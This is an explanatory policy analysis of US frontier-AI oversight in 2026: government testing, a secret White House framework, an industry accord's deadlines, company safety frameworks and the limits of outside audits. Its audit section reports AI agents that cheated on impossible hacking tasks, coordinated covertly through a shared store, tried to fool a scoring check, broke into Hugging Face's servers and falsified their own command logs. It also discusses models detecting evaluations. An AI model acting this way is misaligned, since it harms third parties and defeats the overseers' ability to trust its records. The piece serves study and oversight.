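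OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but two weeks earlier it had seen the government force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public use. The Commerce Department did this on 12 June by applying export controls, which normally restrict what a company may send abroad. Gold reported that the government was concerned that people could get around the models' internal safeguards. Anthropic called the action overblown and not grounded in technical facts. The two sides eventually resolved the dispute, and Anthropic released the models widely.

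The Center for American Progress argues that these events amount to a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only", and that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. The think tank, a firm critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

The think tank is surely right about the pressure on developers. After 12 June, any developer that received a "request" from the government knew that officials could take its product off the market by other means. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) take a similar view in *The strongest AI bills yet*, where they describe a Senate bill that would require approval before release as in effect formalising what the administration already does. The rest of the think tank's argument is weaker. Taking part in the testing programme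 did not protect Anthropic, but the controls can hardly have been a punishment for staying out, because the company had a testing agreement with CAISI and had recently renegotiated it. Two cases in one month are also thin evidence for a permanent system.

It is less clear that test results affected these decisions much. Transformer judged that the American system for vetting models "has little influence over real outcomes", because neither federal agencies nor companies are legally required to listen to CAISI. Some of the influence seems to lie with people who do no testing. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the contact when Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic, although he does not directly oversee CAISI. If officials can restrict a model without a test and clear one without publishing a test, a company has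 less reason to care about its test results than about who is talking to those officials.

Bills now before Congress would make the decision to deploy a model depend on the test. Under the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use. The Commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers could no longer refuse access, although Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

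### What the public learns

The public learns very little about American tests. CAISI used to publish some of its work, including its evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised the pause with the White House in a letter of 26 June. The pause continued after officials announced in early August that they had finished the framework, and in November ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

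The framework is also secret. In early July the Financial Times reported that the government and companies were negotiating standards for releasing new models, which would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who gets access in the United States and abroad (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework, but it did not release the document or the measures that testers would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

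The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the rules under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records (*Complaint*, 2026). The government responded quickly with 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

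The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that the administration later declined to produce key documents. The refusal came in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The White House appears not to have published the framework since.

This secrecy affects some companies more than others. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that the big developers have read the rules, while developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview. A small company that has never seen the framework cannot plan a launch around it, or tell whether officials are treating the company as they treat its larger rivals. A coalition of groups from the left and the right has called for the framework's publication.

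A developer can refuse to let a government test its model unless it releases the weights openly, as DeepSeek does. Anyone, including a government or a university, can then run the model on a private computer, remove the safeguards and test what is left without the developer's agreement. These tests begin only after release, so if testers find that the model gives dangerous help, they can warn potential victims but cannot get the model withdrawn.

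Even here, the US government has stopped publishing results. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, wrote to the Commerce secretary in August to ask why CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. A Chinese company's trade secrets or a confidentiality agreement with an American developer could hardly be the reason.

### Whom the testers answer to

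CAISSI, as the centre is now called, has had trouble keeping a leader. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job in April after four days. Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July. The head of its parent institute has since also been the centre's acting director.

Meanwhile, the White House has become more involved with CAISSI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Commerce secretary had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. In November, two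 former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions.

A White House official explained the October plan to The Information by saying that problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. This is plausible, given the arguments over who should do the testing. Some people also think that the centre could gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being nearer to the president. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. Its statement instead mentioned Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers, and "continued U.S. leadership".

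Critics told the Associated Press that they feared officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. None of the reports describes an altered finding. But the administration has already stopped the centre from publishing, so officials could keep a finding from the public without altering it. Cairncross's position adds to the concern, because his office refused to release key documents about the framework and he would now be one of two people supervising the testers.

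Political pressure could distort a result in either direction. An administration that wants American companies to stay ahead has a reason to play down a danger in their models. One in a dispute with a particular company, as this one has been with Anthropic, has a reason to exaggerate a danger in that company's model. Testers could also face pressure from developers, who can give them less access next time if they dislike a report. Moving CAISSI's leaders back to the Commerce Department would not remove the pressure from developers, which exists because testing is voluntary.

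The White House could answer much of the criticism by letting CAISSI publish its evaluations again, with dangerous details removed. Developers, rival laboratories and foreign institutes could then compare the results with their own and more easily spot any findings the testers had softened or exaggerated.

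## What must a company set up internally, and by when?

Government testers see a new model for a few weeks at most, and only if its developer agrees. The developer's own staff work with it before then and for as long as it is on sale, so they will have to catch most of the problems. The White House accord deals mainly with how a company organises these staff. It calls for controls, a checking team and a board committee, and on 3 December 2026 its six signatories agreed dates for setting them up. The earliest date is 31 December.

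### Who runs the controls, and who checks them

Engineers and security staff would run the controls from day to day. They write the software that records what a model does, decide which actions set off an alarm, and respond when one goes off. The internal team checks that the controls work. As Mascellino describes it, the board committee receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

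Banks have long used a similar arrangement, the "three lines" model of risk management. For example, a bank might let a trader hold up to $10 million of a company's bonds. The first line is the trading desk, which is responsible for staying under the limit. The second is a separate risk department, which sets the limit, monitors the desk's holdings and can order it to sell. The third is the internal auditors, who work for neither. They periodically check whether the limits and monitoring work, and report to the board.

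The accord has equivalents for the trading desk and the auditors, but not for the risk department. The engineers who build a model and run its controls resemble the trading desk, and the internal team resembles the bank's auditors. The accord doesn't require anyone outside the teams building the model to set limits for them or enforce those limits day to day. A bank without that check would learn about its worst trades from its auditors, after it had lost the money. A careful company might give the job to its safety staff, but another could leave it to the engineers whose launch depends on the decision and still satisfy the accord.

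The internal team also needs some independence from the work it checks. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that an outside assessor's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls under review. The same is true of employees, and the problem may be harder to avoid inside a company because the people who best understand a monitoring system are usually the ones who built it. Desai adds that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, and that neither skill automatically qualifies someone to do the whole job. Her firm sells this kind of assessment, so she has an interest in strict standards, but her argument still holds.

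### Who could delay a release

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on 1 March. On 24 February, the internal team finds that the monitoring software loses records when more than a thousand agents run at once. Engineers need three weeks to fix the fault. The team can report it to the board committee, but the committee next meets in April, after the planned launch.

The accord's four layers give nobody a specific power to postpone the launch, though the chief executive could use their general authority to do so. The committee must ensure that the company fixes the fault, but it could accept a fix made two weeks after the launch. Desai likewise lets the developer decide whether a serious finding calls for more testing, a correction or restrictions on release.

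If the head of the internal team has no power to delay a launch, they have to persuade the chief executive to stop it, probably in the week when everyone else is working towards it. A company could solve this with a rule of its own that lets the head of the team delay a launch until the committee has met. The chief executive would then have to persuade the directors to go ahead.

The committee's strength also depends on who chooses its members. Stock-exchange rules generally treat directors as independent if they have no job at the company and no significant business ties to it. That test doesn't help much where the chief executive also controls the shareholders' vote. Mark Zuckerberg controls the vote at Meta, so he could replace directors who delayed a model he wanted to release.

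### The task force behind the dates

The accord set no dates and named nobody to follow it up. The following week, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Scott Kupor, Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Defense Department.

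The SI Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That started a 120-day window for working out how the government should handle AI, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. The window closes around 12 February 2027. At the same meeting the SI Force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
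- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which have both civilian and military or harmful uses
- "model control and accountability", which is close to the subject of the accord.

Two of the SI Force's jobs affect the companies directly, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Clayton runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Michael is building a system through which companies would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The warning system could matter more than the dates, because a company that has to call an official soon after an alarm needs somebody on duty who knows about the alarm and has permission to call.

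The four leaders told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But the October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites, so the warning carried no specific penalty. Companies may still take it seriously after what happened to Anthropic's models in June.

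Clayton may let the industry create a self-regulatory organisation to set safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Clayton knows such bodies well, because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator that supervises FINRA, a private organisation that writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation of AI can be effective, but that safety and public trust will require the government's involvement. FINRA's example supports his argument, because brokers follow its rules knowing that it can expel them and that the SEC supervises it. An AI body without the power to expel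 members or a regulator supervising it would be closer to an advisory committee.

### The timetable

Representatives of the six companies met the SI Force's leaders on 3 December. SpaceX attended for xAI, which is now part of it. Semafor reported the deadlines first, and the White House published them on X that evening. Stan lists five commitments from the White House statement, and each leaves something important open:

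| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size, independence and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who decides what the minimum is |
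| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of directors, which would check that the company is keeping to the accord | What happens if the committee does not meet |

Press reports disagree about how firm these dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them "binding deadlines" and cites Semafor. But Semafor's wording, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), was "official deadlines" for a "nonbinding accord", so "binding" seems to be a slip. LaCasse also reports that any repercussions for missing the dates are unknown, which makes the deadlines hard to call binding. The companies' dated promise is firmer than the undated one they signed in September, but it has no more legal force.

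In the White House statement, as quoted in a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" only to have the board committee meet. They agreed outright to form the team and hire the auditor, and they "committed" to having the minimum standards. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) quotes less of the statement and applies "will aim" to the measures generally. Under the fuller wording, a company whose committee has not met by the end of January could still say that it had aimed to, but a company with no auditor on 1 January 2027 could not.

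### What the dates leave undefined

The roadmap due in December covers controls that monitor the alignment of models "around critical areas", so that models do not get into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. The statement as reported does not define those areas. They could be the dangers named in the accord, or places such as a company's production servers or the power grid. If a company chose its production servers, it could publish a thorough roadmap and follow it without monitoring test environments like those from which AI agents escaped in 2026. It could therefore miss the kind of incident that led to the accord.

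The December wording also changes the internal team's job. In the accord, the team checks whether the company's monitoring works. In the White House statement, companies are to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Read literally, this asks both the team and the auditor to do the monitoring. Most large developers already have people who monitor their models, so on 31 December they could present those people as the internal team without having created a separate group to check their work. The officials may only have summarised the accord loosely, but a company short of time could still rely on their wording.

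The order of the deadlines is also odd. An auditor hired in December may have to wait until the end of January for the standards for judging the controls. The company might ask the auditor to help write those standards in the meantime. That would save time but create the conflict of interest that Desai warns about, since the auditor would later be checking its own work.

Faisal also reports that companies are due to deliver roadmaps on cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of the year, and that they will communicate with the SI Force through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group. A single channel would help the companies agree on common standards. But if the group reports mainly on the industry as a whole, officials could find it harder to notice that one company is well behind the others.

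The board meetings are due about two weeks before the SI Force's 120-day window closes, so officials could learn what the companies have done before deciding what to recommend. But the companies would have to tell them, and only the roadmap comes with a reported promise to announce anything.

### What the companies already had

The five main model developers among the signatories had already promised at Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety framework. The comparison below covers Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. Companies often rewrite these documents, so the comparison gives the date of each version.

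| Framework | What triggers action | What the company then does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dangerous capabilities, including weapons and faster AI research | Publishes risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals | Chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", with board oversight |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | High: adequate safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group; the board can reverse them |
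| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels", including for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research | Reviews a written argument that the risk is acceptable before an outside launch | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta, February 2025 | Serious help with a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack | High risk: no release. Critical risk: development stops | Senior managers |
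| xAI, August 2025 | Test scores, such as the share of restricted questions a model answers | Adds safeguards until the score is within the limit | Staff who "own" particular risks have responsibility for them |

xAI's threshold is the most exact. Its model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. If testers ask 200 such questions and the model answers eight, it passes at 4%, and if it answers 12, it fails at 6%. This makes the result easy to check, but it measures how often the model refuses. A model that knew how to make a nerve agent and almost always declined to explain it would pass. OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model is able to do, so the same model would count as High and would need safeguards before release. That is a better guide to the danger from a stolen copy, though people can argue for much longer about whether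 a model has reached it.

The frameworks also differ on who can stop a launch. OpenAI's arrangement is the clearest. When it restructured in October 2025, its agreement with Delaware's attorney general gave the board's safety and security committee the power to halt a release. That committee was already stronger than the one in the accord, so OpenAI could probably meet the January deadline by putting the accord on its agenda. Meta's framework left the decision with senior managers, so an independent committee would change more at Meta.

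All five companies can amend their frameworks. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and still keeps stronger protections than the rival. The clause openly addresses competition, but two companies with the same clause could each cite the other's release as a reason to relax their own requirements. A California law that took effect in January 2026 has limited companies' freedom to amend a little by requiring large developers to publish and explain significant changes to their frameworks.

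The frameworks and the accord complement each other fairly well. The frameworks contain thresholds and some rules about release, but mostly give less detail on who checks that staff follow them. The accord deals only with checking and contains no thresholds. A company could combine the two in January by adopting its framework as its minimum internal standard. The internal team would then have specific requirements to check, such as whether staff finished the required tests before a launch.

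### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

A decision by Anthropic in November 2026 shows how a framework works in practice. The company's policy includes a threshold that is reached when AI greatly accelerates progress in AI. If models help build their successors faster, the company may have less time to test and secure each model before the next one arrives.

Under an early version of the policy, from October 2024, Anthropic would reach this threshold if AI advanced as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. The company measured progress by "effective compute", the computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly a thousandfold increase (35 × 35 = 1,225) in a single year. Anthropic has since changed the wording, but the threshold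 still applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it.

Because of that feature, Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold, and it said so on 10 November in an amended filing for its public share offering. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones, and no single test result triggered the decision. A precautionary threshold ought to work this way, because a company that waits for proof of a dangerous acceleration will have little time left to respond. But outsiders will find such a decision difficult to assess without internal data of the kind that Anthropic had shown to METR, the independent evaluation group. Anthropic did have a strong reason to be careful in a securities filing, since investors can sue over misleading statements.

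Anthropic's next obligations depend on which version of the policy applies. Under the 2025 version, it would have needed security strong enough to prevent a hostile state from stealing the model's weights. It also expected to have to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. If it could not implement the required safeguards, it would have had to stop. Anthropic removed that automatic stop in the February 2026 rewrite, arguing that one company pausing alone might leave the field to less careful rivals. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company's main duty is to explain in published risk reports how it is handling the danger. It can therefore continue after crossing the threshold and honestly reporting that it has done so.

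The accord would not have changed this outcome, because its layers deal with faulty controls and Anthropic's controls had not failed. To slow the company down, the directors would have to decide that the acceleration itself was the problem, and neither the accord nor the December timetable calls for them to consider that.

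## How could outsiders check that a company is complying?

Outsiders checking a company's safety promise may want to know whether the company did what it promised, whether it did the work well, or whether its model is safe. These questions can have different answers. A company that promised to test whether each of its models could help someone make biological weapons might run the test on time but give the model such poor instructions that it fails every task. The company would have kept its promise, but nobody would know from the test whether the model was dangerous. Another company might break the same promise by skipping the test, yet release a model that happens to be harmless.

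| Question | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company do what it promised? | Dated records, such as test logs, the auditor's contract and the board committee's minutes | The company and its auditor, and the public where the company promised to publish |
| Did it do the work well? | The test tasks, the instructions and full records of the model's attempts, with an expert to judge them | The company and any outside evaluator |
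| Is the model safe? | Results from realistic tests, records of ordinary use, and incidents | The company, its customers and the victims of incidents, each of whom has only part |

Most of this evidence is inside the company, so what outsiders can learn depends mainly on how far the company lets them in.

### Published documents

Anyone can read a company's safety framework, its risk reports, or a system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Sometimes this is enough to tell whether a company kept its word. For example, a company has broken its promise if it said it would publish a risk report by 1 June and has not done so by 2 June.

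An expert reader can also find weak reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI doing AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such surveys.

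But a reader can't see what a company left out. METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's next risk report, in August, and the differences between them show how much this can matter. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up that AI gave its research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

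Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's "less than two". Anthropic could defend its wording as accurate, but most readers would have assumed that the figure was some way below two. The difference mattered because an early version of Anthropic's policy had set its threshold for faster AI research at a doubling.

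METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which nobody could have worked out from the public wording alone.

### Tests through the public interface

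Anyone with an account can test a released model, which is a good way to check claims about how it behaves. A university team could ask a chatbot 200 restricted questions about weapons, count how many it answers, and compare the result with the developer's published limit. Other teams could then repeat the test.

It is a poor way to check anything else. If the chatbot refuses a question, the team can't easily tell whether the model itself refused or a separate filter blocked the request, and the developer can quickly change either one. The result also doesn't show whether the company ran its own tests before release, which is what most of the commitments concern.

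The public also can't test models that have no public interface. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of an internal OpenAI research model that the company did not intend to release and that customers could not have tested. The White House accord and the Paris Call both cover models in training, so outsiders need another way to check a large part of what companies promised.

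### Deeper access to the model

Besides a version of its model with reduced safeguards, a developer can give evaluators copies saved at different stages of training. It can also let them read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The chain of thought is particularly useful when a test goes wrong. If an agent deletes a file it was told to keep, the chain of thought may show whether it misread the instruction or deliberately ignored it.

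Some developers already allow outside testing before release. METR published summaries of its pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Evaluators with this access can judge whether a company tested its model well by running better tests and comparing the results. They still can't prove that a model is safe, even if it passes every test.

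### What a clean test proves

Suppose evaluators give an agent 3,000 tasks and it never tries to leave its test environment. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The evaluators can then ask how high *p* could be before such a clean record became unlikely, taking "unlikely" to mean a chance of 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean runs, the upper limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

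If an agent completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, its true failure rate may be much lower than 0.1%, or even zero. But an agent that fails on average once in every thousand runs would also complete all 3,000 without a failure about one time in 20, so the test can't confidently rule out any rate below 0.1%. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 1,000 failures, which might be tolerable if each were a badly formatted table, but not if each were a break-in. Evaluators would need about three million runs without a failure to show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million.

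Even these limits assume that every run provides new information. Evaluators often reach a large number of runs by repeating a smaller set of tasks. If they ran 30 tasks 100 times each, and the agent did the same thing every time it repeated a task, they would have only 30 independent observations. The upper limit would then be about 10%, not 0.1%.

The tests must also resemble real use. An agent might behave perfectly on 3,000 tasks it can complete, then look for ways around its restrictions when a customer gives it an impossible one. If the evaluators never included an impossible task, their 0.1% figure would not apply to that situation.

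A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. It might also be just as suspicious during ordinary work, so its suspicion wouldn't distinguish tests from real use. But evaluators can't assume either. If they discarded 96% of 3,000 clean runs as possibly unrepresentative, 120 would remain, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 2.5%. At that rate, a million uses could produce 25,000 failures. Discarding so many runs is pessimistic, but it shows how much a reassuring result can depend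 on assuming that the model behaves the same when nobody is testing it.

Evaluators can compare runs in which a model mentions that it may be in a test with runs in which it doesn't, though a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. Records of the model's ordinary work would be better evidence, because nobody set that work up as a test, but only the company and its customers have them.

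### Internal records and the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face gave outsiders a rare chance to study such records. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined them at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had been running its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible, because the program can't be broken into through that flaw. Agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

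OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. On 8 July one agent began leaving messages there by creating folders named with the messages. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used the store as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, but the agents spent days trying to fool it. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might give the others useful information.

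The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. The next morning, the same agent found that uploading a malicious dataset would make Hugging Face's server return unrelated data, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. In their chains of thought, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but they joined because they expected it to help the group.

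Testing one agent at a time would probably have missed this. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack. One agent's discovery led hundreds of others to misbehave, so their runs were far from independent, and the rule of three can't be used on results like these.

The investigators also had to check whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant records. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in this set, OpenAI gave them an overlapping set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

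This is a clever check, and other auditors could copy it. If a company had held back its worst transcripts, the auditors would find messages whose writers appeared in none of the transcripts they were given. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check isn't foolproof, but a company would have to alter both consistently to deceive the auditors.

The agents had altered some of the records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. In October METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record their models' behaviour as critical to security. This matters for the accord too, because an auditor may be relying on logs that the company's own agents can edit.

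The volume of records was another problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so three people couldn't read them all in six days. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. METR didn't catch Sol lying but wasn't confident of noticing if it had. A model from another developer would have been a more independent reader, though OpenAI might not have wanted to send confidential transcripts to a rival.

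### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's other large investigation of 2026 examined how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI helping with the research. This was harder to establish than a break-in because there was no single event to reconstruct.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises an assessment for which METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The scores included those of unreleased models, though METR didn't ask to try those models.

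Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, which covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

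Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate applied to well-specified tasks, which may not be a good guide to open-ended work. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it.

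The interviews helped explain what had changed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. But staff were much less reliable on numbers. In informal polls, they estimated on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa points out that faster staff don't make the company's models improve at the same rate, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

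Outsiders can't properly check METR's main conclusion, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The published benchmark analysis doesn't rule out an acceleration of only 1.1 times, so a reader who accepts METR's estimate of "about twice" has to rely partly on its judgement of evidence that the public can't see.

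Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace could help its rivals do the same, which would give everyone less time to test each model. But the same reason could justify withholding almost any good evidence on this subject, so the public may never see much of it. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

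METR insisted on the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These disclosures make the redactions less misleading because readers know roughly what is missing.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

An outside victim can reveal a failure even when the developer would prefer to keep it quiet. Hugging Face could see the intrusion on its servers and published a timeline, which matched what METR found in OpenAI's transcripts about when Hugging Face cut the agents off. When an incident stays inside the developer's own network, there is no outside victim to report it. The public knows that agents also compromised OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July because OpenAI described it at Black Hat, a security conference.

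The number of incidents a company reports is hard to interpret. A company with good monitoring might find and report twelve in a year, while a careless one notices only two and looks safer as a result. The Decoder reported in July that METR wanted AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. A full log would help an auditor more than a list of published incidents, because the auditor could pick alarms at random and check what the company did about each.

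Employees may know things that aren't in any log, such as a manager's decision to skip a test or ignore an alarm. A whistleblower is one of the few people who could expose a company that was deliberately deceiving its auditor. But one employee usually sees only part of what happened, and may misunderstand it or have a grudge. Most will also worry about losing their jobs or breaking their confidentiality agreements. The California law that took effect in January 2026 protects some employees who report serious dangers. An auditor could also help by promising employees anonymity and interviewing them without their managers present.

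### What a credible audit needs

METR's two investigations were probably the most thorough outside checks on AI companies in 2026, but neither would have satisfied the accord's auditor clause, which concerns whether a company's controls work. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. These questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the break-in or the company's plans for fixing the problem. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the unauthorised message boards that its agents had been using in training since May.

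A credible auditor needs to be able to follow a problem beyond the agreed dates and questions. OpenAI showed some flexibility by inviting the investigators back twice, which extended the planned two days to six. But according to Bot Mutiny, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. There may have been an innocent reason, but a company that can cancel part of an audit midway could use that power to avoid a bad finding.

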